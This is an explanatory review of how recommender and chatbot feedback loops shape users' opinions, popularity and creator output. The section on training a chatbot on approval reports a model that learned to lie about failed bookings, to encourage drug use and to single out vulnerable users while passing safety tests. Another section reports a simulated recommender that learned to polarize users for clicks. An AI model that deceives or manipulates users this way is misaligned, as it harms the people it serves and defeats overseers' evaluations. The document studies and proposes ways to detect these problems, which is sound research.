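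In one simulation, 1% of 100,000 items were "problematic" and the users were inclined to like them. The recommender showed these items more and more, even when they made up only 0.1% of the items. Ordinary items with similar features led the recommender to them.

Kalimeris and colleagues then ran an experiment on Facebook's video recommendations. They selected users who had seen a lot of borderline nudity, which Facebook's rules allowed: it made up more than 25% of the videos they saw over a week. For half of these users, they multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1. The experiment lasted three weeks and had 37,000 people in each group. The treated group saw less of this material, and their overall interactions, such as likes and comments, rose by up to 2%.

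So reducing one kind of content did not lower engagement here, whereas more randomness does in Rossi's model. Kalimeris and colleagues conclude that echo chambers can give users a bad experience. But the experiment didn't measure whether anyone's tastes had changed. The same result could occur if the system had overestimated how much these people wanted such videos, or if they had grown tired of them.

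### Do headlines move opinions?

Rossi and colleagues assume that a headline can change readers' opinions even if they don't click on the article. They defend this assumption as cautious because, if only clicked articles could change opinions, readers' own bias would add to the feed's. This defence leaves open how much influence a headline has.

Repeated exposure can have some effect when people have no opinion yet. Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues (2023), in *Headlines win elections*, had participants browse newspaper pages that mentioned invented politicians, and then held a mock election. In four experiments, people preferred the politicians whose names had appeared more often, unless the news about them was clearly negative.

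Existing opinions move less. *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information* reports an experiment in which 935 climate skeptics read either an article about climate change or an unrelated one. The climate articles shifted an overall index of attitudes by 0.072 standard deviations. Most of that effect came from belief that climate change is urgent, which shifted by 0.230 standard deviations.

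Rossi's example assumes much more influence than this. A reader who starts at −0.5 and sees one favorable headline moves by 0.15 × 1.5 = 0.225. If people's opinions were spread evenly over the scale, that would be about 0.39 standard deviations, more than five times the measured effect on the overall index, even though the skeptics read a whole article rather than one headline.

But a smaller effect per article doesn't necessarily mean a smaller final effect. If a and c were both 0.015 instead of 0.15, the formula would give the same resting points of 0.60 and −0.30, but the opinion would need about 23 articles instead of two to move halfway to its resting point. The resting points depend on the ratio of c to a, which is how strongly new items pull compared with the person's starting beliefs. An experiment with a single article measures only c, the pull of new items.

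Small effects can also add up across people. Jennifer Allen and colleagues estimated that vaccine-skeptical Facebook posts without a fact-checker's warning lowered users' intention to get vaccinated by 2.3 percentage points. Allen roughly calculated that this amounts to about three million people, according to Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation*. The estimate combines persuasion measured in surveys with the number of people who saw each post, so it isn't a direct observation of people changing their minds on Facebook.

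### Do tastes keep drifting?

Psychologists have found effects in both directions. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) reviewed them in relation to recommenders in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*. One is mere exposure, the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. In an experiment with pictures of invented products, each extra showing of a product shape raised its rating by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, but by only 0.03 points when the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was.

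Hedonic adaptation has the opposite effect, with pleasure fading back towards a person's usual level. In one experiment, listeners' enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points on a 100-point scale between ten seconds and one minute in. In another, three 15-second looks at a painting lowered people's happiness with it by about 12 points. These experiments were short, and neither effect by itself predicts what a person will like after a year. Curmei and colleagues criticize models in which people end up consuming a single type of content almost exclusively, because real people are unlikely to behave that way.

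*Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) notes that boredom turns the reinforcing loop into a balancing one. Data from 7,176 users of Kuaishou, a Chinese video app, contain evidence of such boredom. *CIRS* (2022) found that satisfaction dropped when people saw many similar videos within a short time. The study inferred satisfaction from how much of each video people watched and how long they spent in the comments.

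TikTok users' viewing histories don't show a steady narrowing of topics. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (Masood, Kannan and colleagues, 2025) used an AI model to classify the content of 2.65 million videos from donated viewing histories. On a given day, people spent much of their time on a few topics, but those topics changed often. Feeds became more individual over time and did not converge on trending videos. *Consensus or conflict?*, a review of research on recommenders and polarization, finds more evidence that people see a narrower range of content than that they are completely closed off from other content.

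These findings are evidence against limitless drift in topics, as in the models of Jiang and Kalimeris. They are much weaker evidence about opinions, because a person's feed could move from cooking to football to immigration and back while the immigration videos became steadily more one-sided. The findings are compatible with Rossi's model, in which opinions shift by a limited amount and then stay there.

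### Users who choose

Researchers using automated accounts that blindly follow YouTube's recommendations have found that the recommendations lead to increasingly partisan or conspiratorial videos. But real people's browsing records suggest that they mostly reach extreme videos in other ways, such as through links on other websites. In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023) built a simulation to explain how both findings could be true.

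The model has 600 users, whose politics range from left to right, and 600 items on five topics, from Far Left to Far Right. Each of the two extreme topics has 75 items, which appeal strongly to a few users and hardly at all to the rest. The recommender offers each user 20 items at a time, based on what the ten most similar users have consumed.

In the first version, new users picked from these recommendations at random, like the automated accounts. Extreme items became more common wherever the user started. For users who began with one Far Right item, that topic's share of recommendations rose from about 13% to 17% in 20 steps. In the second version, users were more likely to pick items that appealed to them. Extreme topics then never made up a larger share of their choices than if they had picked from the whole catalog, and on average the recommender reduced consumption of extreme items.

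Horta Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the effect does not depend on politics and would be the same for any niche subject, such as Japanese carpentry. They compare their simulation to an existence proof because it shows that a simple model can produce both findings, but does not show that YouTube works this way.

The simulation keeps tastes fixed, so it can't show whether recommendations change them. It measures amplification by comparing what people consume with what they would choose based on their own tastes. If a feed had shaped those tastes over years, the measure would still count them as the user's own.

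*The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models users who know that content influences them and respond by consuming less of what the system recommends. In this model, users could prevent or limit unwanted changes in their opinions and still get some value from the platform, but they would first have to notice the influence.

### An experiment with more random feeds

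*Exploring the Role of Randomization on Belief Rigidity in Online Social Networks* (Proma, Baten and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment on randomness with 163 people in the United States, lasting about an hour. In each of five rounds, participants rated a statement about spending money on climate change from 0 to 6 and explained their rating. They then saw three other people's answers and could change their own. Finally, they chose three people to follow.

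One group got recommendations of people with similar ratings and saw the answers of everyone they followed. The other group got mostly random recommendations, and after the first round they saw the answers of one person they had chosen to follow and two random people.

Participants changed their rating 22.9% of the time in the first group and 27.4% in the second, a difference that was not statistically significant. In both groups, people tended to move towards the answers they saw, with similar correlations (0.34 and 0.31). This gives some support to Rossi's assumption that people absorb agreeable and disagreeable items in much the same way. When people changed their rating, they gave other participants' answers as the reason only about half the time.

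The two groups differed most clearly in whom they followed. The average gap between a participant's rating and those of the people they followed was 1.20 points in the first group and 1.55 in the second. Part of this difference was unavoidable, because the second group had more dissimilar people to choose from. Participants in the second group still preferred people closer to their own view. The people they saw but didn't follow were 2.10 points away on average.

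The figures from the 2024 preprint support the claim that people given a more varied selection will follow a somewhat more varied set of people. This is narrower than Proma's claim, in the University of Rochester's *Your social media feed is built to agree with you*, that randomization weakens the feedback loop and makes users more open to differing views. Proma and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only immediate changes. Each round also used a new statement, so the experiment could not track one opinion through repeated exposure, where Rossi's model predicts the largest effect.

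## Objectives that reward changing the user

In Rossi's model, the recommender responds only to the reader's clicks, and any change in the reader's opinion is a side effect. If developers instead train a recommender to raise engagement over weeks or months, changing the user can improve its score.

Side effects can still last a long time. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomized field experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign for a social good. The campaign changed how people used the platform, and the recommender learned from that behavior. As an unintended result, the platform remained more engaging after the campaign ended.

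Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, propose telling the two cases apart by comparing a trained system with the one that the same training would have produced if recommendations couldn't affect what users like later. If the two systems would ever make different recommendations in the same situation, the real system "exploits" its influence on users.

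### A two-day example

Suppose a feed shows a user one video a day for two days, either a cooking video or an angry political one. At first, the user has a 50% chance of clicking on the cooking video and a 40% chance of clicking on the political one. Seeing a political video on the first day raises the chance that the user will click on another to 70%.

| Videos shown | Expected clicks, day 1 | Expected clicks, day 2 | Total | Total if tastes couldn't change |
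|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking, cooking | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Political, political | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

A recommender that maximizes the next click shows cooking on both days. The political video would get 0.1 fewer clicks than cooking on the first day, and the gain on the second day doesn't count towards that decision. A recommender that maximizes clicks over both days shows politics twice.

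The last column applies Kasirzadeh and Evans's comparison. If tastes couldn't change, both recommenders would start with cooking, so only the two-day recommender's first choice depends on its influence over the user. The comparison is less useful on the second day, because even a next-click recommender would react to a user whose tastes had already changed.

Developers usually use reinforcement learning to build systems that plan ahead. It trains a system to choose actions that bring the highest total reward over time. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a discount factor, γ. In the example, changing the user brings a higher total reward if 0.4 + 0.7γ is greater than 0.5 + 0.5γ, which is true when γ is above 0.5. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, and the system is called myopic.

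### Myopic systems can still gain from change

Making each system myopic may not be enough if developers then select the systems that perform best, as the coin example suggested. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* with a simple game in which a program plays against its own previous choice. Defecting earns half a point more in the current round, but cooperating earns a full point more in the next one. A myopic program should therefore always defect, even though cooperating would earn more over time.

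Ordinary myopic training almost always produced defection. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program and regularly replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best 20%. Copies that happened to cooperate benefited from their own earlier cooperation, so they scored well and spread. In large populations, cooperation became common, although each copy still learned only from its immediate reward.

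Another myopic method kept cooperating in three of five runs without any such selection. Its current choice usually matched its previous one, so it credited the current choice with benefits that came from the previous one.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. Seeing an article always increased a user's interest in its topic, and users who liked the top article came back more often. Selecting the recommenders with the most accurate predictions improved accuracy sooner, but it also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. The extra change appeared only among recommenders more than 60% accurate. Users were certain to change in this simulation, so the result measures only how much selection added to that change.

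Real platforms also select among systems. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes ranking models at Pinterest that predict users' reactions. Engineers separately tune the weights on these predictions to get people to return more often without reducing immediate engagement, and test changes on live users for three to four weeks. Each model is an ordinary predictor, but this process could still favor weights that gradually change what people like. The tests measured activity and return visits, so they can't show whether this happened.

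### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans studied systems designed to plan ahead. In their causal diagram, a recommendation can affect a user's opinions, which affect later clicks and therefore the reward. They call user tampering "learnable" if a system could increase its reward this way. They tested separately, in a simulation, whether training produces such a strategy.

A recommender chose 30 political posts, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. One of the five simulated users, the "strong left" user, initially clicked on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. Posts from the opposing side raised partisan users' chance of clicking on their own side's posts, to a maximum of 75%. The researchers based this rule on evidence that seeing opposing views on social media can increase polarization.

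The trained recommender first showed left-wing users mainly centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed what kind of users they were. In the second quarter of the session it switched to mostly right-wing posts, even though these got few clicks, and then showed mostly left-wing posts for the rest. Right-wing users got the reverse. The centrist user, whom the posts couldn't polarize, got posts that matched their initial tastes. The recommender used the same strategies on partisan users it hadn't been trained on.

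A rough calculation shows how this can increase total clicks. Thirty left-wing posts would get about 12 clicks from the strong left user. If eight right-wing posts were enough to raise the user's click rate to the 75% maximum, those eight would get 0.8 clicks and the other 22 posts would get 16.5, for a total of 17.3.

In the simulation, however, a cruder recommender scored about as high as the tampering strategy. It chose sources at random for the first third of the session and then kept to the one with the most clicks, so it polarized users only by chance. Repeated training still led to the tampering strategy.

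That strategy works only if opposing posts backfire. In Rossi's model, people move towards what they see, as participants tended to do in Proma's experiment. If people respond this way, a recommender would gain nothing by showing a left-wing user right-wing posts first. It could strengthen the user's views by showing left-wing posts from the start, which would look like ordinary personalization.

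### Predicting and penalizing changes in taste

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes checking before release whether a recommender would shift its users' preferences. The method trains a model on past records to estimate users' current preferences and predict their next choices. It then simulates those users with the new recommender, adding each simulated choice to the user's history before predicting the next.

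The method compares the resulting preferences with two baselines. One is the user's initial preferences. The other is the user's "natural" preferences, meaning those that would have developed if the feed had shown random items. The training objective then becomes:

score = engagement by current preferences + engagement by initial preferences + engagement by natural preferences

The second and third terms measure how much the chosen items would have appealed to the user with those other preferences. In the two-day example, the political videos are worth 1.1 clicks by the user's current tastes and 0.8 by their initial tastes, for a total of 1.9. The cooking videos are worth 1.0 by each, for a total of 2.0. Adding the second term alone makes the two-day recommender choose cooking.

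Carroll and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users whose choices were less random when they had certain tastes. A recommender could therefore better meet its objective by moving users towards those tastes.

| Recommender | Engagement by current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
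| Reinforcement learning with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Reinforcement learning produced 31% more engagement than the myopic recommender, but it shifted users' choices toward items that were worth nothing to them by their original tastes. Penalizing changes in taste prevented most of this shift and reduced engagement by 30%. Few platforms would consider that reduction slight, as Carroll and colleagues do.

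These figures come from training and testing with full knowledge of how the simulated users changed. A real platform would have to rely on a learned model of those changes. When the researchers used such a model, the penalized recommender still scored higher than the unpenalized one, but the estimates understated the harm. The unpenalized recommender's estimated total across the three measures was 8.91, compared with a true total of 6.33.

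### Training a chatbot on approval

A language model can learn to manipulate people without planning far ahead. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, talk with users played by other language models. After each round of conversations, they trained the model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then repeated the process.

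In one scenario, users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave better ratings if the model encouraged them.

In a third scenario, which came closest to rewarding a change in the user, people were unsure whether to try something harmful. Those who did it had a good experience and gave later messages higher ratings, so the model learned to leave out the risks and make the harmful choice more likely. The researchers acknowledge this setup was unrealistic.

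In a later experiment, only 2% of users in the drug-use scenarios were vulnerable to encouragement. The model learned to identify these users from their background information and encouraged their harmful behavior, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when that information didn't describe them as gullible. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original.

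Two attempted fixes had mixed results. Adding conventional safety data barely reduced the harmful behavior, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data, though it improved the model's test scores. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations often helped, but in the booking scenario the model switched from lying about bookings to talking people out of making them.

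All this happened in conversations with only one or two steps, so a short horizon offers little protection when the reward comes immediately after the manipulation. Williams and colleagues didn't find significantly more harm in experiments with up to ten steps, and they attribute this to unstable training.

The study used no real users, and its models are now old. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) provides some evidence from a chatbot in public use. Its developers found that models trained to predict users' reactions were unsuitable as a direct reward. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery was common, so the ratings encouraged the same behavior that had already caused trouble at ChatGPT. Users also tended not to rate clarifying questions, which made long answers look better. The developers now use these predictions only as an extra score when ranking possible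 responses. These findings support the concern that user ratings are easy to exploit, but they aren't evidence that a deployed chatbot learned to target vulnerable people.

### Engagement as a proxy for value

Developers use engagement as an objective because it is easy to record, but people don't always value what they react to. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that clicks and viewing time over-represent quick emotional reactions, which are more frequent and easier to predict than considered judgments.

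*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) considers users whose impulses conflict with their longer-term goals. Maximizing engagement may serve these users very badly. In the paper's model, they can try to correct the algorithm by committing to a plan for what they will engage with, so the work of aligning it falls to them.

Raw activity can be misleading even for predicting whether people will return. Wang and colleagues looked for behavior that came before rarely active Pinterest users became regular ones. In raw counts, clicking a lot and browsing many categories lightly looked like good signs, but both became bad signs when the researchers counted actions per item shown and compared them with the same person's recent behavior. Saving items and exploring related ones were good signs under both methods.

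Returning often is still only a proxy for value. Someone may open an app every day because it is useful, or because they have a habit they would like to break.

### Which changes are legitimate?

Short horizons remove the direct reward for planning to change someone, but they don't stop accidental drift. Krueger and colleagues tried to address the additional problem of selection by moving each program to a different copy of its environment at every step, so it couldn't benefit from changes it had caused. This mostly worked in the simple tests but not on the simulated news site. Short horizons also have drawbacks. *RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025) notes that maximizing immediate reactions can make recommendations repetitive and narrow.

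Penalizing change requires a baseline, and neither of the two used by Carroll and colleagues is neutral. If the baseline is a person's initial tastes, the system will resist any new interest. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of someone who becomes interested in politics independently of the system but still sees little of it because the system relies on an outdated profile. The "natural" baseline, which is how tastes would change under a random feed, allows for some change. But a random feed also influences people, and what it shows depends on what is most common in the catalog. Carroll and colleagues would ideally compare users with people who had access to all content and could process it, but no such people exist.

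Lerman recommends asking users about their longer-term preferences, for example through surveys on the platform, which could help separate what people value from what they click on. But platforms can influence survey answers as well as clicks, and Lerman acknowledges that exposure may change people's values over time. Krueger and colleagues warn that any system trained on human feedback might improve its score by making people easier to satisfy.

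The hardest problem is deciding which changes are acceptable. If the political video in the two-day example were an introduction to chess, the click rates could be the same, but many people would welcome a recommendation that helped someone discover a hobby. Pinterest already encourages similar discoveries. Wang and colleagues doubled the weight of training examples in which people engaged with items unlike their established interests, and the share of weekly users with two or more kinds of interest on the site rose by 0.18%. Some of these people may have developed new interests, while others may have found content for interests they already had.

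Asking for the user's approval isn't enough, because the answer can depend on whether they are asked before or after the change. The new chess player and the new fan of angry political videos might both be happy with their feeds now, even if both would have said beforehand that they weren't interested. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models this problem by letting a person's reward function, which measures how good each outcome is for them, change in response to an AI system's actions. The same outcome can then be good by one version of the person's values and bad by another. The paper compares eight definitions of alignment for this situation. Each could either allow undesirable influence or make the system too cautious to be practical.

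One alternative is to judge a change by how it happened. Krueger and colleagues, for instance, don't want to prevent good arguments or evidence from changing people's minds. But a click log doesn't record why someone changed their mind.

### Long-horizon learning on real platforms

Kuaishou, the Chinese video app, has the clearest published example of a recommender that uses reinforcement learning across many visits. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes training it to shorten the time before people return. The discount factor was 0.95 per visit, so a gap between visits counted about half as much if it came 13 visits later.

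The system influences the choice of videos indirectly, by setting eight weights for each request that determine how much predictions such as watch time, likes and comments count in the ranking. Compared with the previous method for setting these weights, it made people open the app 0.45% more often after about 100 days, and the number of daily users rose by 0.2%. Kuaishou has launched it fully.

Another Kuaishou system, described in *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025), is designed to increase the long-term value of relationships between users and creators. In a test on 20% of short-video feed users in late 2024, it increased weekly retention by 0.021%.

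Such systems appear to be uncommon. Ben Ayed and colleagues at Pinterest wrote in 2025 that reinforcement learning was still rare in very large recommenders. Their own system plans only within a single session. In a live test on a video platform, it increased the number of videos watched for more than ten seconds by 15.81%.

Some systems described as reinforcement learning don't optimize for the long term. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) reports that deployed systems such as OneRec learn to match the scores of an existing ranking model. Other companies pursue long-term goals by simpler means. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a live test in which Spotify ranked recommendations using estimates of how much people would keep listening to something after discovering it. Pinterest's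 method also avoids the kind of reinforcement learning that is hard to train.

Better simulations of users could make long-term planning easier for recommenders. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains a language model on large engagement logs to predict how users will react, then uses that model to train a recommender. The language model's predictions improved as the user's history grew from 10 to 150 interactions. If a simulator like this captures how people's tastes change, a recommender could learn to exploit those changes before it is used with real people. Developers could also use the simulator to run the checks that Carroll and colleagues propose.

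The evidence for harmful steering still comes largely from simulations. Krueger, Kasirzadeh and Carroll all built changeable preferences into their simulated users, and Williams designed simulated users that rewarded harmful answers. Carroll and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that nobody had measured how much undesirable influence on preferences occurs in practice.

Kuaishou's results don't settle the question, since people may open an app more often simply because its recommendations have improved. Averages can also hide effects on a minority. If everyone initially opened the app equally often, a 0.45% increase could mean that everyone opened it slightly more often, or that 2% of people opened it 22.5% more often and everyone else opened it as often as before.

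## How ranking changes what becomes popular and what gets made

A feed also uses some users' reactions to decide what to show others. If a song does well with its first few hundred listeners, the system may play it to millions more. Musicians, video makers and politicians can see what succeeds, and may change what they make next.

### How an early lead grows

Cumulative advantage is a reinforcing loop in which things attract attention because they are already popular. Suppose an app offers two new songs. Without a ranking, 60% of listeners would choose song A and 40% song B. The app puts whichever song has more plays at the top, which makes each listener 25 percentage points more likely to choose it.

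When A is ahead, 85% of listeners choose it. When B is ahead, 65% choose B, so B's lead tends to grow even though most people prefer A. The first listener has a 40% chance of putting B ahead. The lead may switch a few times, but B ends up permanently ahead in about 27% of cases. The app's owners would see only one outcome, and whichever option won would look like a clear public favorite.

If the top position added only five points, B would get 45% of plays while it was ahead, and A would always overtake it eventually. In this example, the less appealing song can stay on top only if the boost is larger than ten points.

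### The same songs in eight worlds

Nobody can rerun history to see whether a different song would have become the hit, so Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran several versions of the same music market at once in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. Their website, Music Lab, offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 people, most of whom came from a site for teenagers. Participants chose which songs to hear, rated them and could download them.

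One group saw only the names of the songs and bands, so its downloads measured how appealing each song was without social influence. The researchers randomly assigned everyone else to one of eight "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Each world's counts started at zero. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, participants who could see the counts saw the most downloaded songs listed first.

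In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the group without counts. Results also differed more from one world to another than between random halves of that group. Both effects were stronger when popular songs were listed first. Very appealing songs seldom flopped and unappealing ones seldom became hits, but the success of the others varied widely. Salganik and colleagues suggest that experts are bad at predicting hits because the outcome depends partly on chance events that haven't happened yet.

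It is less clear how long such distortions last. Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, showed participants inverted popularity figures, so that unpopular songs looked popular. For most songs the false popularity became real, though the most appealing ones eventually recovered. Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, re-examined experiments that had started with a strong bias towards inferior options and found that the better options gained ground in every one. In a new experiment that ran until the shares settled, the better option won each time.

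Van de Rijt concludes that an inferior product can dominate permanently only if the feedback is unusually strong, as with the 25-point boost above. The feedback in a modern feed may well be that strong. Music Lab's visitors could always find all 48 songs, but a feed selects a few posts from thousands, so a post that falls behind early may get no more views and never recover.

### Herding among language models

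Language models now choose and rate things too, sometimes after seeing what other models have chosen. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, October 2026) repeated the Music Lab design with 13 models. The study used 48 newly generated songs, presented as titles and lyrics without sound. Each simulated participant, or agent, had an age, a gender, a country and favorite kinds of music. It picked four titles, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend.

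For each model, 1,440 agents worked without seeing how many times each song had been recommended. Another 16 worlds of 720 agents showed these counts, and eight of them also listed the most recommended songs first. The models never changed, so earlier recommendations could affect later ones only through the counts.

Seeing the counts changed what every model recommended. When songs were in random order, the models' recommendations moved, on average, about nine times as far from their independent choices as people's downloads had in Music Lab. When popular songs came first, they moved about four times as far as people's downloads had. The first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than the song's appeal did for 12 of the 13 models when the order was random, and for all 13 when popular songs came first.

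People also corrected their mistakes more reliably than the language models did. In 15 of Music Lab's 16 worlds with visible counts, the second half of the downloads matched the songs' appeal more closely than the first half did. In the ranked worlds, the average correlation between downloads and appeal rose from 0.58 to 0.66. With language models, downloads moved closer to the songs' appeal in some worlds and further from it in others, and the average change with ranking was close to zero. Hashemi and colleagues note that correction might still occur over a longer run.

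Models that reason step by step before answering herded less, and GPT-5's herding was close to the human level when popular songs were listed first. Across the 13 models, those with higher scores on a general capability index tended to depart less from independent choice. The strongest models of late 2026 weren't in the study and may herd less. Even the models that were less easily influenced did not reliably correct themselves.

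The comparison with people is rough, because Music Lab's visitors heard real music and sampled as many songs as they liked. Letting agents pick 12 titles instead of four weakened the herding but did not remove it. Each population also consisted of copies of one model, and a mixture of models, or of models and people, might behave differently.

### When retraining makes people's choices more alike

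A recommender can have similar effects without showing users any counts, because it learns from the counts. *Emergent Instabilities in Algorithmic Feedback Loops* (2022) simulated recommenders that retrained on choices they had influenced, and found that the same item could be popular in one run and unpopular in another.

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017), Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt asked whether retraining also makes people's choices more alike, which they call homogenization. They simulated 100 users whose tastes never changed. At each step, ten new items arrived and every user picked one, based on how much they expected to like it and how high it was on their list. The simulation gave the second position 57% of the weight of the first, and the tenth 16%.

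Chaney and colleagues measured how alike two users were by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number either had chosen. If two people have each watched ten videos and five are the same, the result is 5/15, or 0.33. People with similar tastes should often choose the same things, so the researchers compared each recommender with an ideal one that knew exactly what everyone liked, and counted only the extra overlap.

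A recommender that was trained only once produced a little extra overlap, which soon faded. When it retrained at every step, the extra overlap kept growing, but users didn't get items they liked better. Among randomly paired users, the extra overlap was largest when the system simply recommended whatever was popular, and smallest when it matched item descriptions to users' tastes. The worst-served users tended to have the most extra overlap with their nearest neighbor. Chaney and colleagues suggest that people with unusual tastes may lose most, because a simple model describes them poorly.

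Users can make similar choices without a few items dominating. Two of the recommenders made users' choices about equally similar, but one spread demand much more evenly over the catalog. This is possible because people can choose similar things to others in their small group while different groups choose different things.

In an early test, Chaney and colleagues gave some training examples more weight than others to compensate for the recommender's influence. This made users' choices less alike and gave users items they liked better. The corrections for predictive policing described earlier use the same principle.

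### More variety for each person, less overall

In the simulations by Barlacchi and colleagues mentioned earlier, individuals' choices could become more varied while total demand became more concentrated. For example, suppose four listeners each play four songs a week, three by their own favorite artist and one by a star they all know. After following a recommender's suggestions, each plays two songs by their favorite and two by the star. Everyone's listening is now more evenly divided, but the star's share of all plays has risen from 25% to 50%. Researchers call this combination the diversity paradox.

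The simulations started from the purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 people on the music site Last.fm. Each time a simulated user chose something, they took it from the recommender's top 20 with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate. Otherwise they chose for themselves, mostly picking items that were popular with everyone or that they had often chosen before. The recommender retrained every month for two simulated years.

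The study measured variety with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all items get equal shares and close to 1 when one item gets nearly everything. After two years, Last.fm users who relied more on recommendations divided their listening much more evenly among artists. On Amazon, the effect on individual customers was small, but total demand usually became more concentrated. With one of the eight recommenders tested, the Gini coefficient for all purchases was 0.71 if nobody followed recommendations and 0.95 if everybody always did. With it, coffee sold 36% more at an adoption rate of 80% than at 20%, while electrical outlets sold 86% less.

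The choice of recommender made a large difference. A simple method that suggests items similar to a person's earlier choices led Last.fm users to more obscure artists, and at full adoption it increased variety both for individuals and overall. The recommender that had made demand on Amazon more concentrated mostly led Last.fm users to divide their time more evenly among artists they already played. This increases variety as measured by the Gini coefficient, even though it involves no new artists.

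These results compare different adoption rates only at the end of the two years. When Barlacchi and colleagues followed each group through time, individual variety fell steadily at every adoption rate. A hypothetical example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose the Gini coefficient, which is higher when habits are less varied, starts at 0.30 for light users of recommendations and 0.20 for heavy users, and rises by 0.15 for both. The final values are 0.45 and 0.35, so heavy users still have more varied habits than light users, but less varied habits than they had at the start.

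Barlacchi and colleagues go too far in concluding that the gain in individual variety is illusory, because the two comparisons answer different questions. The trajectory shows whether people's habits are narrowing, and the snapshot shows whether they would have narrowed less with a different adoption rate. If variety falls at much the same speed however often people follow recommendations, something else probably causes much of the fall. One candidate is the simulation's rule for independent choices, which sends people back to items they have often chosen before.

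### What creators gain by specializing

All these experiments and simulations leave out the people who make the songs and products. Chaney and colleagues pointed out that companies such as Netflix already used data on what people watched to decide what to produce. Creators can likewise use a ranking to decide what to make, which changes the catalog the recommender chooses from.

Game theorists study this by looking for an equilibrium, a situation in which no creator would gain by making something else. In *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (2022), Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt ask when creators will specialize. Imagine that half of all viewers care only about cooking and half only about football. A video has a cooking quality x and a football quality y, and the platform shows each viewer the video with the highest quality on their subject. Making a video costs:

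cost = (x² + y²)^(β/2)

The number β determines how steeply costs rise with quality. Creators can offer a quality of 1 on both subjects by making one mixed video, such as one about what footballers eat, or two specialized ones.

| β | Cost of one mixed video | Cost of two specialized videos |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |

The mixed video is cheaper to make when β is below 2, and specializing is cheaper when β is above 2. The equilibrium in their model changes at the same value. If β is 2 or less, there is an equilibrium in which all creators make the same mixture. Above 2, every equilibrium has more than one kind of video.

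*Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (Hron, Krauth and colleagues, 2022) examines how a platform's settings affect creators. In its model, the platform shows higher-scoring items more often but leaves some of the choice to chance, which is called exploration. Suppose four creators can each put in the same limited effort. Each can make a specialized video, with a quality of 1 on one of two subjects and 0 on the other, or a mixed video, with a quality of 0.71 on both. The chance that a viewer sees a video is proportional to e^(quality/τ), where a larger τ means more exploration.

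If all four make mixed videos, each gets 25% of views. When τ is 0.1, a creator who switches to cooking gets 86% of the cooking fans' views and almost none of the football fans', or 43% of all views. When τ is 1, the same switch lowers the creator's share to 22.5%. Exploration can therefore make the feed more random while giving creators a reason to make similar things. In tests based on movie and music data, Hron and colleagues found that the diversity of what creators would make depended strongly on the amount of exploration.

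Both models assume that creators know how the ranking works and can calculate their best response. Real creators usually have to learn what works from the reactions to each post.

### Learning outrage from likes

In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) analyzed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. People whose expressions of outrage got more likes and shares were more likely to express outrage again. Two experiments with 240 participants in total supported the idea that the feedback caused the change.

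People also copied the tone of those around them. In politically extreme networks, where outrage was already common, users responded less to likes and shares. An algorithm that gives popular posts a larger audience also gives their authors more likes to learn from, though people can learn from likes in a chronological feed too.

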